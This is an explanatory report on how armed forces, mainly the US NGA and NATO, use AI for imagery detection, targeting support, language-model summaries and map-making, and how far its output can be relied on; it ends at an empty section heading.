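# Military use of AI for intelligence, mapping and environmental monitoring, and how far its output can be relied on

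## What do militaries use AI for when they watch, map and measure the world?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in satellite and drone images, draw and update maps, and forecast weather and sea conditions. Commanders receive the results as reports, alerts, maps and annotated pictures, which intelligence staffs call products. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes one such product, live drone or satellite video in which a computer model has drawn a yellow box around a possible target. An officer views the video on the Maven Smart System (MSS), which the American company Palantir built. US and NATO staffs use MSS to view sensor data, targets and their own forces on one map.

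An officer who acts on that picture relies on the map underneath and the weather forecast as well as the box. The map has to show the right building in the right place, and the forecast has to stay accurate until the aircraft arrives.

Geospatial intelligence, or GEOINT, is intelligence about places and activities that analysts draw from imagery, maps and other data tied to locations. In the United States, it is produced by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has about 16,000 staff. In *Transforming Terrain*, a public Council on Foreign Relations interview, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who became the agency's director in 2022, summed up its mission as targeting, warning and safety of navigation. Targeting includes telling a commander how sure analysts are that a vehicle or building belongs to the enemy. For warning, analysts establish what is normal at a place and watch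 for change. Safety of navigation depends on charts and on the coordinate system that military maps and civilian phones share.

Environmental monitoring supports all of this work. Cloud can prevent a satellite from photographing a site, waves can keep a landing craft from reaching a beach, and soft ground can stop tanks. MSS now handles these data alongside military data. In February 2026 National Guard officers took a class on the system and its capacity to process data "from weather to troop locations", according to a photo caption in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Most of the public evidence on these uses is American, and more of it covers targeting than maps or weather.

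### What the sensors record

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, as an ordinary camera does. The sharpest commercial ones resolve about 30 centimeters per pixel, so a family car covers roughly 15 pixels by 6. That is enough to count vehicles and often to tell a truck from a tank, but not to recognize a face or read a number plate. These cameras don't work in the dark, and they can't see through cloud, smoke, roofs or a thick canopy of leaves.

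Radar satellites work through cloud and at night because they send out their own microwave pulses and build an image from the echoes. These images take practice to read. Metal looks bright, calm water looks black, tall buildings seem to lean toward the sensor, and a moving truck can appear beside the road it is driving on. Painted markings, such as a red cross on a hospital roof, don't show up.

Thermal infrared cameras detect heat, so they work at night and can show that an engine ran recently. Thick cloud blocks them, and around dawn and dusk a vehicle may have the same temperature as the ground behind it. Drone video lets an analyst watch people load a truck and follow where it goes, but its view is narrow, so a camera following one truck misses what happens on the next street.

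Light and radio waves fade quickly under water, so navies use sound. Active sonar sends a pulse and times the echo, while passive sonar only listens. Temperature and salinity bend sound, which can leave zones where a submarine is very hard to hear. A rock can also look much like a mine on a sonar image of the seabed.

None of these sensors records what a building is used for. A school and a barracks may have the same walls, yard and roof, so an analyst needs other information to tell them apart.

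### Models, detections and errors

A trained model is a program whose behavior comes from examples instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Analysts label many images by outlining and naming the objects in them, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Whitworth said that some of the people who do this labeling have thirty or forty years of experience. NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* links to a report that the agency planned to spend more than $700 million on labeling.

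When the trained model processes a new image, it produces detections, each with an object's predicted type and location. Suppose an image contains 10 missile launchers and the model makes 12 detections, 8 of them correct. The other 4 detections are false alarms, and the 2 launchers the model did not detect are misses. Precision, the share of detections that are correct, is 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall, the share of real objects that the model finds, is 8 out of 10, or 80%.

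Each detection also carries a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Staff can take a score of 0.9 to mean that nine in ten such detections are right only if somebody has checked that the model's scores match its results on images like those it now processes. Specialists call a good match calibration. Staff can set the software to hide detections below a chosen score. A higher cut-off brings fewer false alarms but more misses, so the right setting depends on which mistake is worse. A navy looking for mines will accept many false alarms, while an air force choosing what to bomb has reason to accept few.

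Rarity makes the problem harder. Whitworth pointed out that a traveler at an airport gate faces the camera willingly, and the face fills about 80% of the picture. The objects the NGA searches for fill about 0.00002%, or one part in five million, a figure he deliberately kept imprecise, and their owners are often hiding them. If software cuts a region into a million image tiles and 100 of them contain a launcher, a model that finds 90 of the launchers and wrongly marks one empty tile in a thousand will produce about 1,000 false alarms, or eleven for every launcher it finds.

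The uses described so far rely on computer vision models, which turn images into detections. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, mainly take in and produce text. In MSS they answer questions that staff type in plain English. According to CSIS, a former NGA official told the journalist Katrina Manson that they can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time. Their characteristic error is a fluent sentence that no evidence supports. Forecasting models use the present state of the air or sea to compute a later one. Forecasters can check their models more easily than image analysts can, because they can compare each forecast with the weather that followed, whereas nobody may ever visit the place in enemy territory where a model detected an object.

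A decision-support system is software that gives a person information or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. It may contain one or more of these models. Whitworth put Maven in this class, calling it "a decision-making aid".

Wood, Robbins and colleagues argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that critics often attack "military AI" in general when their objection fits only one type of system. Bias over how people look is a serious worry for the face-recognition software that Clearview AI has offered to Ukraine, but it hardly arises for Primer's software, which transcribes and summarizes intercepted radio speech. The risk there is that a system trained on speakers of other dialects may treat a harmless local expression as suspicious. Wood and colleagues also argue that a tool that condenses intelligence leaves the gravest decisions with people, whereas one that recommends targets may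 let people hand over the judgment of who lives or dies. They want researchers and regulators to name the system they mean and to drop the word "AI" wherever possible.

The argument is sound on the causes of error but weaker on the consequences. Wood and colleagues concede in a note that an intelligence tool and a targeting tool can make the same mistake, and that only the use of the output differs. In practice, the same output may serve both uses. When a language model summarizes a vision model's detections, as in MSS, a false detection can be repeated in a briefing, and a criticism of the vision model then applies to the language model's summary as well.

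### Why armed forces adopted these tools

Militaries first turned to AI because they were collecting more imagery than people could review. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than trained analysts could watch, and some of it was never seen. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told the think tank CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. At that rate, keeping up with this one commercial supplier would take about 31,000 analysts, nearly twice the whole staff of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). The estimate may overstate the work needed, since Maxar sells imagery and much of what satellites photograph is empty sea and land that nobody needs to inspect closely. But the NGA expects its data to as much as triple within five to ten years.

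Analysts also lost time gathering data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, estimated that people once spent 97% of their time collecting it from separate systems and 3% making sense of it. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* reports a similar complaint at NATO. Colonel Arnel David, who runs the alliance's Maven team, told a conference in Brussels, "We're drowning with data."

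Militaries also use AI to act on targets faster. A mobile missile launcher can leave before anyone acts on an image of it, and Whitworth, who once ran the search for movable targets in Iraq, called that work one of the hardest things he had ever done. In late 2020, soldiers and Marines at a base in North Carolina used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank, then passed its position to a Marine missile system. The transfer took 743 minutes, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. By 2024, a general in the same corps put it at under one minute. That figure measures how fast the data reached the missile unit, not whether the position was correct.

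### Project Maven from 2017 to 2026

The inflatable tank was part of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply commercial AI to surveillance video and satellite images. Google, an early partner, pulled out in 2018 after more than 3,000 of its workers, according to the American news program Democracy Now!, had signed a letter of protest. Palantir soon replaced Google and has remained the main industrial partner.

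Much of the development then took place in the army's XVIII Airborne Corps. In its Scarlet Dragon exercises, which began in 2020, soldiers and programmers worked side by side to find, approve and fire at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study based on interviews and a visit to one exercise, credits this arrangement for the system's rapid progress. It also reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm did worse when the weather changed, and the developers had to improve it. Some operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. Engineers call this kind of mismatch between the training data and the conditions of use "distribution shift", and in these cases people caught it because they were watching for it. The corps finished another round of exercises in spring 2026 (Breaking Defense, 2026).

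In 2022 the Pentagon split the program. The NGA took over the imagery work, including the production of computer-vision models, in January 2023. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the MSS licenses and managed the functions that work on text. Two similar names have caused confusion ever since. Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025) explains that NGA Maven is the imagery-analysis tool, while MSS is Palantir's wider software, which combines NGA Maven's detections with reports on friendly units, social media posts and other data.

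On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo that reunited MSS under the AI office. According to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026), MSS was to become a program of record, with its own line in the defense budget, by the end of September. The NGA was to give up administration and oversight, and the Pentagon's research and engineering branch was to take over the power to authorize the system to operate. By the time of the memo, the ceiling of Palantir's contract had grown from $480 million in 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion.

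A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that a program that shows commanders the situation is fundamentally different from one they use to direct attacks, and that the new status could in theory move MSS from the first role toward the second. The distinction matters for reliability because a wrong detection does more harm the closer it is to the order to fire.

The number of users rose steeply. Whitworth counted 20,000 users of NGA Maven in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, gave figures for Maven of about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 that September. The war in Iran took place between those dates. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

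Public information about military AI has not kept up with its use. In the autumn of 2026, after a presidential order on terminology, the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office and removed most of its officials' names from its website. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm in November who directs the MSS program.

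### Twenty people and two thousand

Almost every account of Maven's benefits includes the same comparison between two targeting cells. Probasco wrote that the XVIII Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Whitworth repeated the comparison in 2025, saying that the 20 could "match and even exceed" the older cell. CSIS quotes Probasco's passage as the most striking public measure of how much MSS raises productivity.

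The comparison measures labor. Probasco does not say whether the two cells were equal in targets per day, minutes per target or something else. Army Times describes it as the same workload, but adds that the 2003 cell covered a wide area and numerous targets in a real invasion, while the 20 soldiers took part in a demonstration. The count of 20 also leaves out the people at the 21 or more companies that helped build the system, including engineers who were beside the soldiers during exercises, and the labelers who had prepared the training data long before. Besides AI, the newer cell had the benefit of twenty years of improvements in networks and many more satellites.

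The comparison does not cover accuracy. The organizers of an exercise know where they put the practice targets, so they can count false alarms and misses, but neither Probasco nor Whitworth gives such a count for either cell. The claim supports the view that far fewer soldiers can now handle a given flow of targets, but it does not show whether they choose the right targets more or less often.

Army leaders hope a unit will be able to make 1,000 good decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

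### Adoption outside the United States

NATO is the best-documented case. Its communications agency, NCIA, completed the purchase of NATO's own version of MSS on 25 March 2025 (*NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). The system reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. This means that it met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations, the command that runs NATO's missions (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*, 2026). A separate board cleared it for NATO's classified network. The announcement gives no figure for how often the system's detections are right.

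NATO's version of the Maven Smart System has more than 10,000 users and runs on the alliance's own servers. Countries that supply data keep some control over its use. An officer says in SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* that if a country marks an image "not for targeting", the software can keep it out of the targeting screens. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* reports that the system can run language models from Meta and the French company Mistral, and that its developers added more than 50 applications during 2025. Eighteen NATO members also pool national and commercial satellite imagery through a program that has been working since December 2025, according to NCIA's *The Alliance Persistent Surveillance from Space (APSS) programme reaches Initial Operational Capability*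 (2025).

Israel uses one system, Lavender, to rank people as possible targets and another, Gospel, to propose buildings and infrastructure as targets. Wood and colleagues note that outsiders know about Lavender mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. There is even less public evidence about China. Asked to compare China with the United States, Whitworth said that everyone had to be impressed by the growth of Chinese surveillance coverage, but doubted that Chinese staffs pass bad news to their leaders as quickly as American ones do. This is a rival's opinion and doesn't cover how well Chinese models work.

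Ukraine has its own system, Delta, which puts reports from drones, satellites and troops on a shared digital map. Its allies also give vetted Ukrainians access to commercial satellite images through an NGA portal, and from 2022 Ukrainian forces had a basic version of Maven to help them identify Russian vehicles, people and buildings. Airwars, a British organization that monitors civilian harm in war, calls Maven's results mixed and lists several things that hinder it, including snow, dense foliage and decoys.

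## How does sensor data become an intelligence report?

Software and people share the work of turning a satellite image into an intelligence report. Collection managers choose which area the satellite will image, and software corrects the image and works out its exact location on the earth. A trained model then marks objects in the image. Analysts check some of the marks, compare them with other sources, and write and send out their conclusions. Some information is lost at every step, and the commander who reads the report rarely knows what was left out.

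An imaginary case makes the steps easier to follow. A commander wants to know whether mobile missile launchers have left their base.

### Taking the picture

The commander's staff send a request to collection managers, who decide which satellite photographs which place and when. In his GEOINT Symposium keynote, Whitworth (2025) said that a new tool had cut the time to create a request from 60 minutes to five in exercises. NGA also plans a service that will continuously offer managers options based on the satellites' limits, standing needs and sudden events. People still decide which requests come first. When a reporter asked who has the final say in a dispute over satellites, Whitworth told the Defense Writers Group (2024) that officials were still working it out.

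The image shows only the place someone asked about, at one moment, so it misses a launcher that drove away an hour earlier. An empty patch on the commander's map can mean that no launcher was there or that no satellite photographed the area. Brett Markham, the NGA's deputy director, said in May 2026 that some people believe the agency can already watch everything all the time, and "I wish that were true," according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*.

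### Putting the pixels in the right place

Before anyone can measure positions on a satellite image, software evens out its brightness, then works out where each pixel lies on the ground, using the satellite's orbit, the camera's angle and a model of the terrain.

The angle matters because satellites seldom look straight down. A point that stands *h* meters above the assumed ground level appears shifted sideways by *h* × tan θ, where θ is the angle between the line of sight and the vertical. At 25 degrees, the roof of a 20-meter building appears about 9 meters from its base. If the terrain model puts the ground 10 meters too low, everything on that ground appears almost 5 meters out of place at the same angle. Technicians can find such errors by comparing the image with surveyed points, but there are few of these in enemy territory. According to GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next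 Phase of Geospatial Analysis*, Whitworth told a conference that an agency can detect all it wants, but the detection is a problem "if you don't know where on Earth it is."

Correction also removes some detail. Many commercial satellites record about 2,000 levels of brightness, and software often reduces these to 256 for screens and models, which can erase a vehicle parked in deep shadow from the image. Fitting the pixels to a map grid blurs edges slightly, and compressing the file for transmission removes a little more detail.

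### How people make a detector

The model that searches the image depends on labels, which are boxes or outlines that people drew around launchers in older images. Whitworth called labeling the essence of machine learning for computer vision, according to Defense One's *NGA deepens push into AI with country's largest data-labeling effort*.

NGA analysts already keep searchable records of what they see, which the agency calls structured observations. An entry might say that three launchers stood at the north end of a base. That helps the next analyst, but it doesn't mark which pixels show a launcher, which a training program needs. Whitworth told the Defense Writers Group that labeling is therefore a separate job and "an additional tax on their time". The agency is trying to convert observations into labels automatically and is also exploring synthetic labels.

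Contractors do much of the rest. In September 2024, NGA invited bids for Sequoia, a data labeling contract worth up to $708 million over as many as seven years (NGA, 2024). A year later it chose Enabled Intelligence, a five-year-old company (Washington Technology, *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract*, 2025). The company's partners include BAE Systems and the satellite firm Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence (Breaking Defense, *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract*, 2025). If the agency spends the full amount over seven years, the labeling will cost about $100 million a year. Defense One cites an estimate that worldwide spending on data labeling was $800 million in 2022. These sums reflect how much human work goes into an automatic detector, but they don't measure the quality of the labels.

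Developers usually start with a neural network trained on ordinary photographs, because it can already pick out edges, textures and shapes. They then train it further on the labeled military images, a step called fine-tuning. In each round, the network predicts boxes and object types. A program compares these with the labels and computes one number, the loss, which grows with every wrong type and misplaced box. The program then adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the loss.

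Developers test the model on labeled images that they held back from training. To decide whether the model's box is correct, researchers commonly divide the area it shares with the label's box by the total area the two boxes cover, and count a result of at least 0.5 as a hit. This rule is strict for small objects. A launcher 12 meters long and 3 meters wide covers about 40 by 10 pixels in an image where each pixel is 30 centimeters across. If the model's box is the right size but is shifted 5 pixels across the launcher's width, the overlap is 200 pixels and the total is 600. The result is 0.33, which counts as a miss, although the box is only 1.5 meters off.

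The test can't reveal mistakes that the labelers made consistently. If they labeled a certain type of fuel truck as a launcher, the held-back images have the same wrong label, and a model that repeats the mistake scores well.

A conventional detector can identify only the types of object on a fixed list. The lists for the XVIII Airborne Corps's broad-area search detectors include missile launchers, towed artillery, radars and ships, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. When an enemy builds a vehicle that isn't on the list, the detector either labels it as something similar or leaves it unmarked. The NGA runs many models instead of one because it can tailor each to a different situation.

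Training continues after a model enters service. Analysts reject or correct its detections, and developers can use those corrections as new labels. Whitworth wants people with decades of experience to review the detections, because adversaries will try to confuse the models and experienced people should notice such attempts sooner. The agency has also taken a system called GAMBLER to army exercises, where the system can produce a model for a unit's needs in hours or days instead of months.

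Analysts' corrections help a model learn more about its false alarms than about its misses. An analyst reviewing the boxes a model has drawn around detected objects can reject the wrong ones, but a launcher the model missed has no box to review. Developers learn of the miss only if someone searches the image without the boxes.

### Running the model

A 10-by-10-kilometer image of the base and its surroundings has about 1.1 billion pixels at 30 centimeters per pixel. Software cuts it into more than a thousand overlapping tiles and runs the model on each. Each launcher fills about 0.00004% of the scene, close to the 0.00002% that Whitworth gave the Council on Foreign Relations. In an interview with The Cipher Brief, he gave a figure of 0.02%, a thousand times more, which a launcher would fill in a cut-out about 400 meters across.

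For each tile, the model returns boxes, each with a type and a confidence score. It often draws several boxes around one vehicle, so the software keeps the box with the highest score and deletes those that overlap it heavily. If two launchers are parked side by side, this can delete the box for one of them. The software also tends to drop the lower-scoring types for each box, so a vehicle that scored 0.55 for "launcher" and 0.40 for "fuel truck" may appear on the screen only as a launcher with a score of 0.55.

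Specialists use the term "inference" for running a finished model on new data. Whitworth said in 2025 that delays in inference had fallen by 80% within a year, and he called speed at this stage the best measure of how good a year the agency was having. That speed measures how soon detections arrive, not how many of them are correct.

### What the confidence threshold does

Staff rarely look at every box. They set a cut-off score, called the confidence threshold, and check only the boxes that score above it. Linker Vision's *Detection Settings* describes a commercial video-analysis product that lets users choose different thresholds for different sets of objects.

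The invented figures below show how much the choice of threshold matters. They extend the earlier example of a million tiles containing 100 launchers. At the size used here, a million tiles would cover about 94,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of Portugal. The last column assumes that an analyst needs 30 seconds per alert.

| Threshold | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct | Time to check all alerts |
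|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97 | 3 | 5,000 | 2% | 42 hours |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 1,000 | 8% | 9 hours |
| 0.7 | 75 | 25 | 150 | 33% | 2 hours |
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 83% | 30 minutes |

At a threshold of 0.3, five analysts would need a full working day to clear the queue, and many of the launchers would have moved by then. At 0.9, one analyst finishes in half an hour and finds that five in six alerts are correct. The map looks clean and the model seems to work very well, but half the launchers are missing from the map. A commander who sees only the map can't tell that someone chose the threshold to save time.

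If the scores are well calibrated, staff should look at a detection when its score exceeds F ÷ (F + M), where F is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm from a miss. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a wasted check, the threshold should be 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05. When the decision is whether to fire, a false alarm may kill civilians, so the same rule gives a far higher threshold. A unit that searches at a low threshold therefore needs a separate, stricter test before it attacks anything.

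### What an analyst checks

An analyst now looks at the remaining boxes and can confirm or reject each one in MSS. For our base, the analyst might recognize a fuel truck by its proportions, or notice that a "launcher" has stood in the same spot since last winter and is probably a decoy. NGA analysts report objects at set levels of certainty, such as "confirmed" and "probable". They choose these after weighing evidence from outside the image, so a score of 0.9 doesn't amount to "confirmed".

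CSIS writes that people remain responsible for validating the labels that AI generates, and that MSS makes this "quick and straightforward" without any loss of rigor. It gives no measurements to support the claim about MSS, and the volume of detections gives reason to doubt it. Whitworth said the NGA receives millions of detections a day and uses AI to sift them. At ten seconds each, checking one million would take about 2,800 hours, or roughly 350 analysts working eight-hour shifts. The NGA has more than 15,000 staff and could find 350 people, but several million detections would need several times as many every day. Software probably screens out most detections before a person looks at them.

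According to the Field Artillery Association, once a satellite has passed over and an algorithm has processed the image, MSS publishes the detections to the whole XVIII Airborne Corps staff in real time. The officer who looks for artillery targets can therefore see a new detection as soon as the imagery analysts do, before they have confirmed it.

### Combining the sources in Maven

The commander also has radio intercepts, drone video and reports from troops. In 2024 US Central Command's version of MSS drew on 179 data sources, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, cited by CSIS. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. Many sensors had their own data formats, and analysts used to move between terminals and carry printouts. By September 2026 MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military once used to analyze data, according to the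 Pentagon AI chief quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

To place these sources on one map, the software has to match records that refer to the same object. For example, an optical image might show a launcher at 10:00 and a radar image might show one 300 meters away at 10:20. These could be two launchers, or one that moved. If the software records two launchers as one, the map will be missing a launcher, while the opposite error leads the commander to plan for a launcher that doesn't exist.

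Several sources can make a conclusion much more reliable, depending on whether they are independent. Whitworth, a targeting specialist for almost 36 years, told The Cipher Brief that he always wants overlapping sources behind an identification. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that an object is a launcher, then receives a radio intercept that is four times as likely with a launcher present as without one. The odds rise to 4 to 1, or an 80% probability. An equally informative intercept from an independent source raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the second report only repeats the first, the odds should stay at 4 to 1.

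In a system with 179 feeds, an analyst can easily miss that two reports describe the same detection. NGA Maven sends its detections to several other platforms, so one detection can come back in another unit's report and look like independent confirmation. The analyst can spot this only if each record shows its original source.

### From a box on the screen to a nominated target

MSS shows yellow boxes around possible targets and blue boxes around friendly forces or places that commanders have declared off limits, according to Wikipedia's article *Project Maven*. A user can also nominate a target from the same screen, which means submitting it for approval to strike.

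In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, the user selects a detection, and the software lists aircraft or other weapons nearby. An algorithm ranks them, and the user compares the time each needs to strike, its distance and its fuel. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result through the sensor feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work had once taken eight or nine systems in which "humans were literally moving detections left and right".

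Moving coordinates by hand was slow, and anyone who retyped them could get a digit wrong. MSS removes that source of error, but each handover also gave another person a reason to check the detection. In a single interface, a mistaken detection can reach the strike order with its coordinates copied perfectly. Whether anyone questions it depends on the approvals a command requires, which the software's design doesn't determine.

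### What language models add

By this stage the staff may have thousands of detections and hundreds of written reports about the area. An officer can ask a language model how many launchers were detected in satellite images of the base this week. Typically, the software turns the question into a database search, gives the results to the language model as text and displays the model's answer. The model may receive only the type, place, time and score of each detection, without the image.

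The model can find patterns only in the records that the search retrieves. If the daily launcher counts at the base are 12, 12, 11, 12 and 4, a summary may report that eight launchers have left. They may have left, or cloud may have covered two-thirds of the base on the fifth day. The model can allow for cloud only if cloud cover was recorded and the search retrieves those records.

Palantir's unpublished documentation, which CSIS reviewed, lists several tools that rely on language models. Maven Threads works on documents that users upload. Maven Agent Studio lets staff use assistants that have access to their organization's own information, and Maven Logic lets people without programming skills build functions around a language model. Another feature helps staff apply the rules on what they may share with allies, which CSIS calls a notoriously slow process. In a March 2026 example from Palantir,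 an assistant took detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the NGA, told Manson that such models can also help analysts interpret what an enemy intends. This is much harder than counting launchers, because satellite images contain no direct evidence of intentions.

Language models also draft and condense text. Whitworth said in 2025 that the NGA had started to train leading commercial models on its own reports. A model trained this way can produce the agency's usual phrasing even when the evidence is weak, so an analyst has to check every "probable" in the draft against the sources.

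Some managers now require staff to use AI. An official with access to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, told staff that if they bring a product they haven't run through AI at least once, "you don't get to come into my office". Another said a commercial subscription at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Both spoke anonymously to Vincent (2026) for *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

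### How much faster?

An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together, these would make targeting fifty times faster. CSIS repeats the claim without saying how anyone measured the speedup or which tasks it covers.

To make the whole process five times faster, language models would have to cut 80% of the time that remained after computer vision had been applied. If reading and drafting took up half of that time, doing both instantly would only double the speed.

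More specific figures are smaller. In *National Security Space Programs*, his testimony to Congress, Markham (2026) said automated tools do about 30% of basic analytic work. If the remaining 70% takes as long as before, the work goes about 1.4 times faster. He also said military commands report finding objects in as little as a fifth of the earlier time "in some cases", which describes the best results at one step. When a reporter asked about Gaza, Whitworth told the Defense Writers Group that one recurring product had taken about 600 staff hours and now took about 200. He credited better record-keeping as well as computer vision. The fivefold claim may hold for some task, but these figures don't support it for targeting as a whole.

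### Which language models the Pentagon uses

Anthropic's Claude was the first leading commercial model on the classified networks where MSS runs. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk, which obliges military suppliers to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using the model. The war in Iran began within days of the refusal, and news reports cited by CSIS describe how Claude was used in the war through MSS.

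Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that all of Palantir's Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster than both of them". Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that the replacement was complete and had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael's department was fighting Anthropic in court and Sankar's company sells MSS, so both had reasons to describe the change as smooth. Neither named the versions in use or gave error rates. Staff who had learned where Claude tended to make mistakes in MSS would have to do so again for each replacement model.

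### Delivery

The finished report on the base might consist of a paragraph, an annotated image and a statement of how certain the analysts are. In a 2024 speech published by NGA, Whitworth said the agency's night watch gives verbal warnings within seconds or minutes and sends written analysis before morning. About 400,000 approved users can also open commercial images on an NGA portal without waiting for a report, and Whitworth said they receive them at the same time as the agency's own analysts.

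Reports tend to lose detail on their way to the front. GAMBLER, the field system, sends its detections to handheld devices connected to tactical radios, so that members of a platoon can see them. The small screens have little room to show the second-best guess, the age of the image or a note that the detection is only probable.

### Reports that no person has touched

Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reports that in June 2025 Whitworth announced the NGA was distributing intelligence products that "no human hands" had touched. The agency labels them "machine-generated GEOINT", and the label distinguishes products where software read the image, which analysts call exploitation, from those it only sent out. This matters to a reader because automatic exploitation replaces a person's judgment, while a product that was only sent automatically may still carry it.

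Whitworth also said that a person may need to double-check the model in targeting, warning and safety of navigation. He sums up the whole agency's work as those three missions, so his caution could apply to almost anything it produces. The agency hasn't made public which products go out unchecked. His successor, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, said in May 2026 that people would stay involved in "decisions that matter the most", according to Breaking Defense's *AI 'blueprint' coming soon to NGA to help 'operationalize' GEOINT* (2026). She left volume, speed and pattern recognition to AI and left people to decide what a pattern means.

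### Models that combine images and text

NGA officials expect multimodal models to take over more of this work. These models process several kinds of data together, including optical, radar and infrared images, written reports and details of intercepted signals. Developers commonly train such a model to turn each input into a list of numbers, so that a picture of a missile launcher and the words "missile launcher" produce similar lists. An analyst can then search images with a written description, even for an object that detectors were not trained to recognise. Whitworth said in 2025 that the agency had at least three multimodal tests under way and that they were making identification faster and more complete, but he gave no figures.

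SpaceNews explains that such a system can keep working when one source fails, for example by relying on radar when cloud hides the base from optical cameras. The commander would still get an answer about the launchers, but it should be less certain without the optical image, because radar gives a different view that often shows a vehicle's type less clearly. When a model merges the images, its output needs to show that one is missing, which an analyst comparing them side by side could see directly.

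## How does AI draw and update military maps?

Suppose the commander decides to send trucks toward the launcher base on a road that crosses a river. The map has to show the bridge in the right place, the height of the ground on both banks, how heavy a vehicle the bridge can carry, and when someone last checked. Mapmakers use the term "attributes" for facts such as a load limit or a building's use. "Data currency" is how recently someone checked a record against the world.

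NGA's database has more than five billion topographic features, which are mapped objects such as roads, rivers and buildings (NGA, 2025). Its aviation staff make about 150,000 updates every 28 days and its maritime staff publish chart corrections weekly, but standing requests from users run on a two-year cycle, with one year for planning and one for production. Crisis requests take a separate route. The agency wants software to do more of the drawing because nobody can redraw five billion objects by hand on these schedules.

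### From pixels to map objects

"Feature extraction" means turning imagery into map objects. To find a launcher, AI only has to draw a box around it in the image, but to make a map it has to trace the outline of each building and the line of each road.

The GlobalBuildingAtlas, a civilian map of 2.75 billion buildings, shows how the process works. *Global Building Area Estimation Products* (Lahrichi, Allabadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the atlas's makers trained a neural network to label each pixel of a satellite image as building or not building. A second network cleaned up the result and separated buildings that touched. Software then traced the edge of each patch to make a polygon, a closed shape defined by its corners, and used a land-cover map to remove false buildings. The makers then merged these outlines with those from other maps.

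The images had pixels about 3 meters wide, so a narrow alley could disappear. *GlobalBuildingAtlas* (2025) notes that outlines drawn from such images can merge adjacent buildings into one. On a military map, that could join a clinic to the warehouse next door and give both a single set of attributes.

Roads are harder to map because they have to connect. Software thins each strip of road pixels to a center line and links the lines into a network. If trees hide 10 meters of a one-kilometer road, the map still shows 99% of it, but route-planning software treats it as two dead ends. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *RoadGIE* that fully automatic models often produce such broken networks. They built a tool that lets an editor correct the model with clicks and scribbles. On 100 images, it cut the work from 73 seconds per image to 15, and agreement with the reference rose from 0.83 to 0.89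 on a scale of 0 to 1. The tool had been trained on images from the same collection, so an editor mapping an unfamiliar country may save less time.

Software or an editor then adds the attributes. Some, such as a road's width, are visible in the image, but others, such as a bridge's load limit, have to come from an older map, an engineer's record or someone on the ground. The editor also checks the outlines against the image and corrects them.

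Other countries use similar software. Ebbutt (2022) described ZEBRA, software from the French company Preligens that uses satellite images to draw roads and buildings for military maps. The company's customers included NATO, the European Union, France, Japan, Britain and the United States. Thirty-two nations also produce map data together at a scale of 1:50,000, so an officer's map may depend on an ally's software and editors.

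### Terrain in three dimensions

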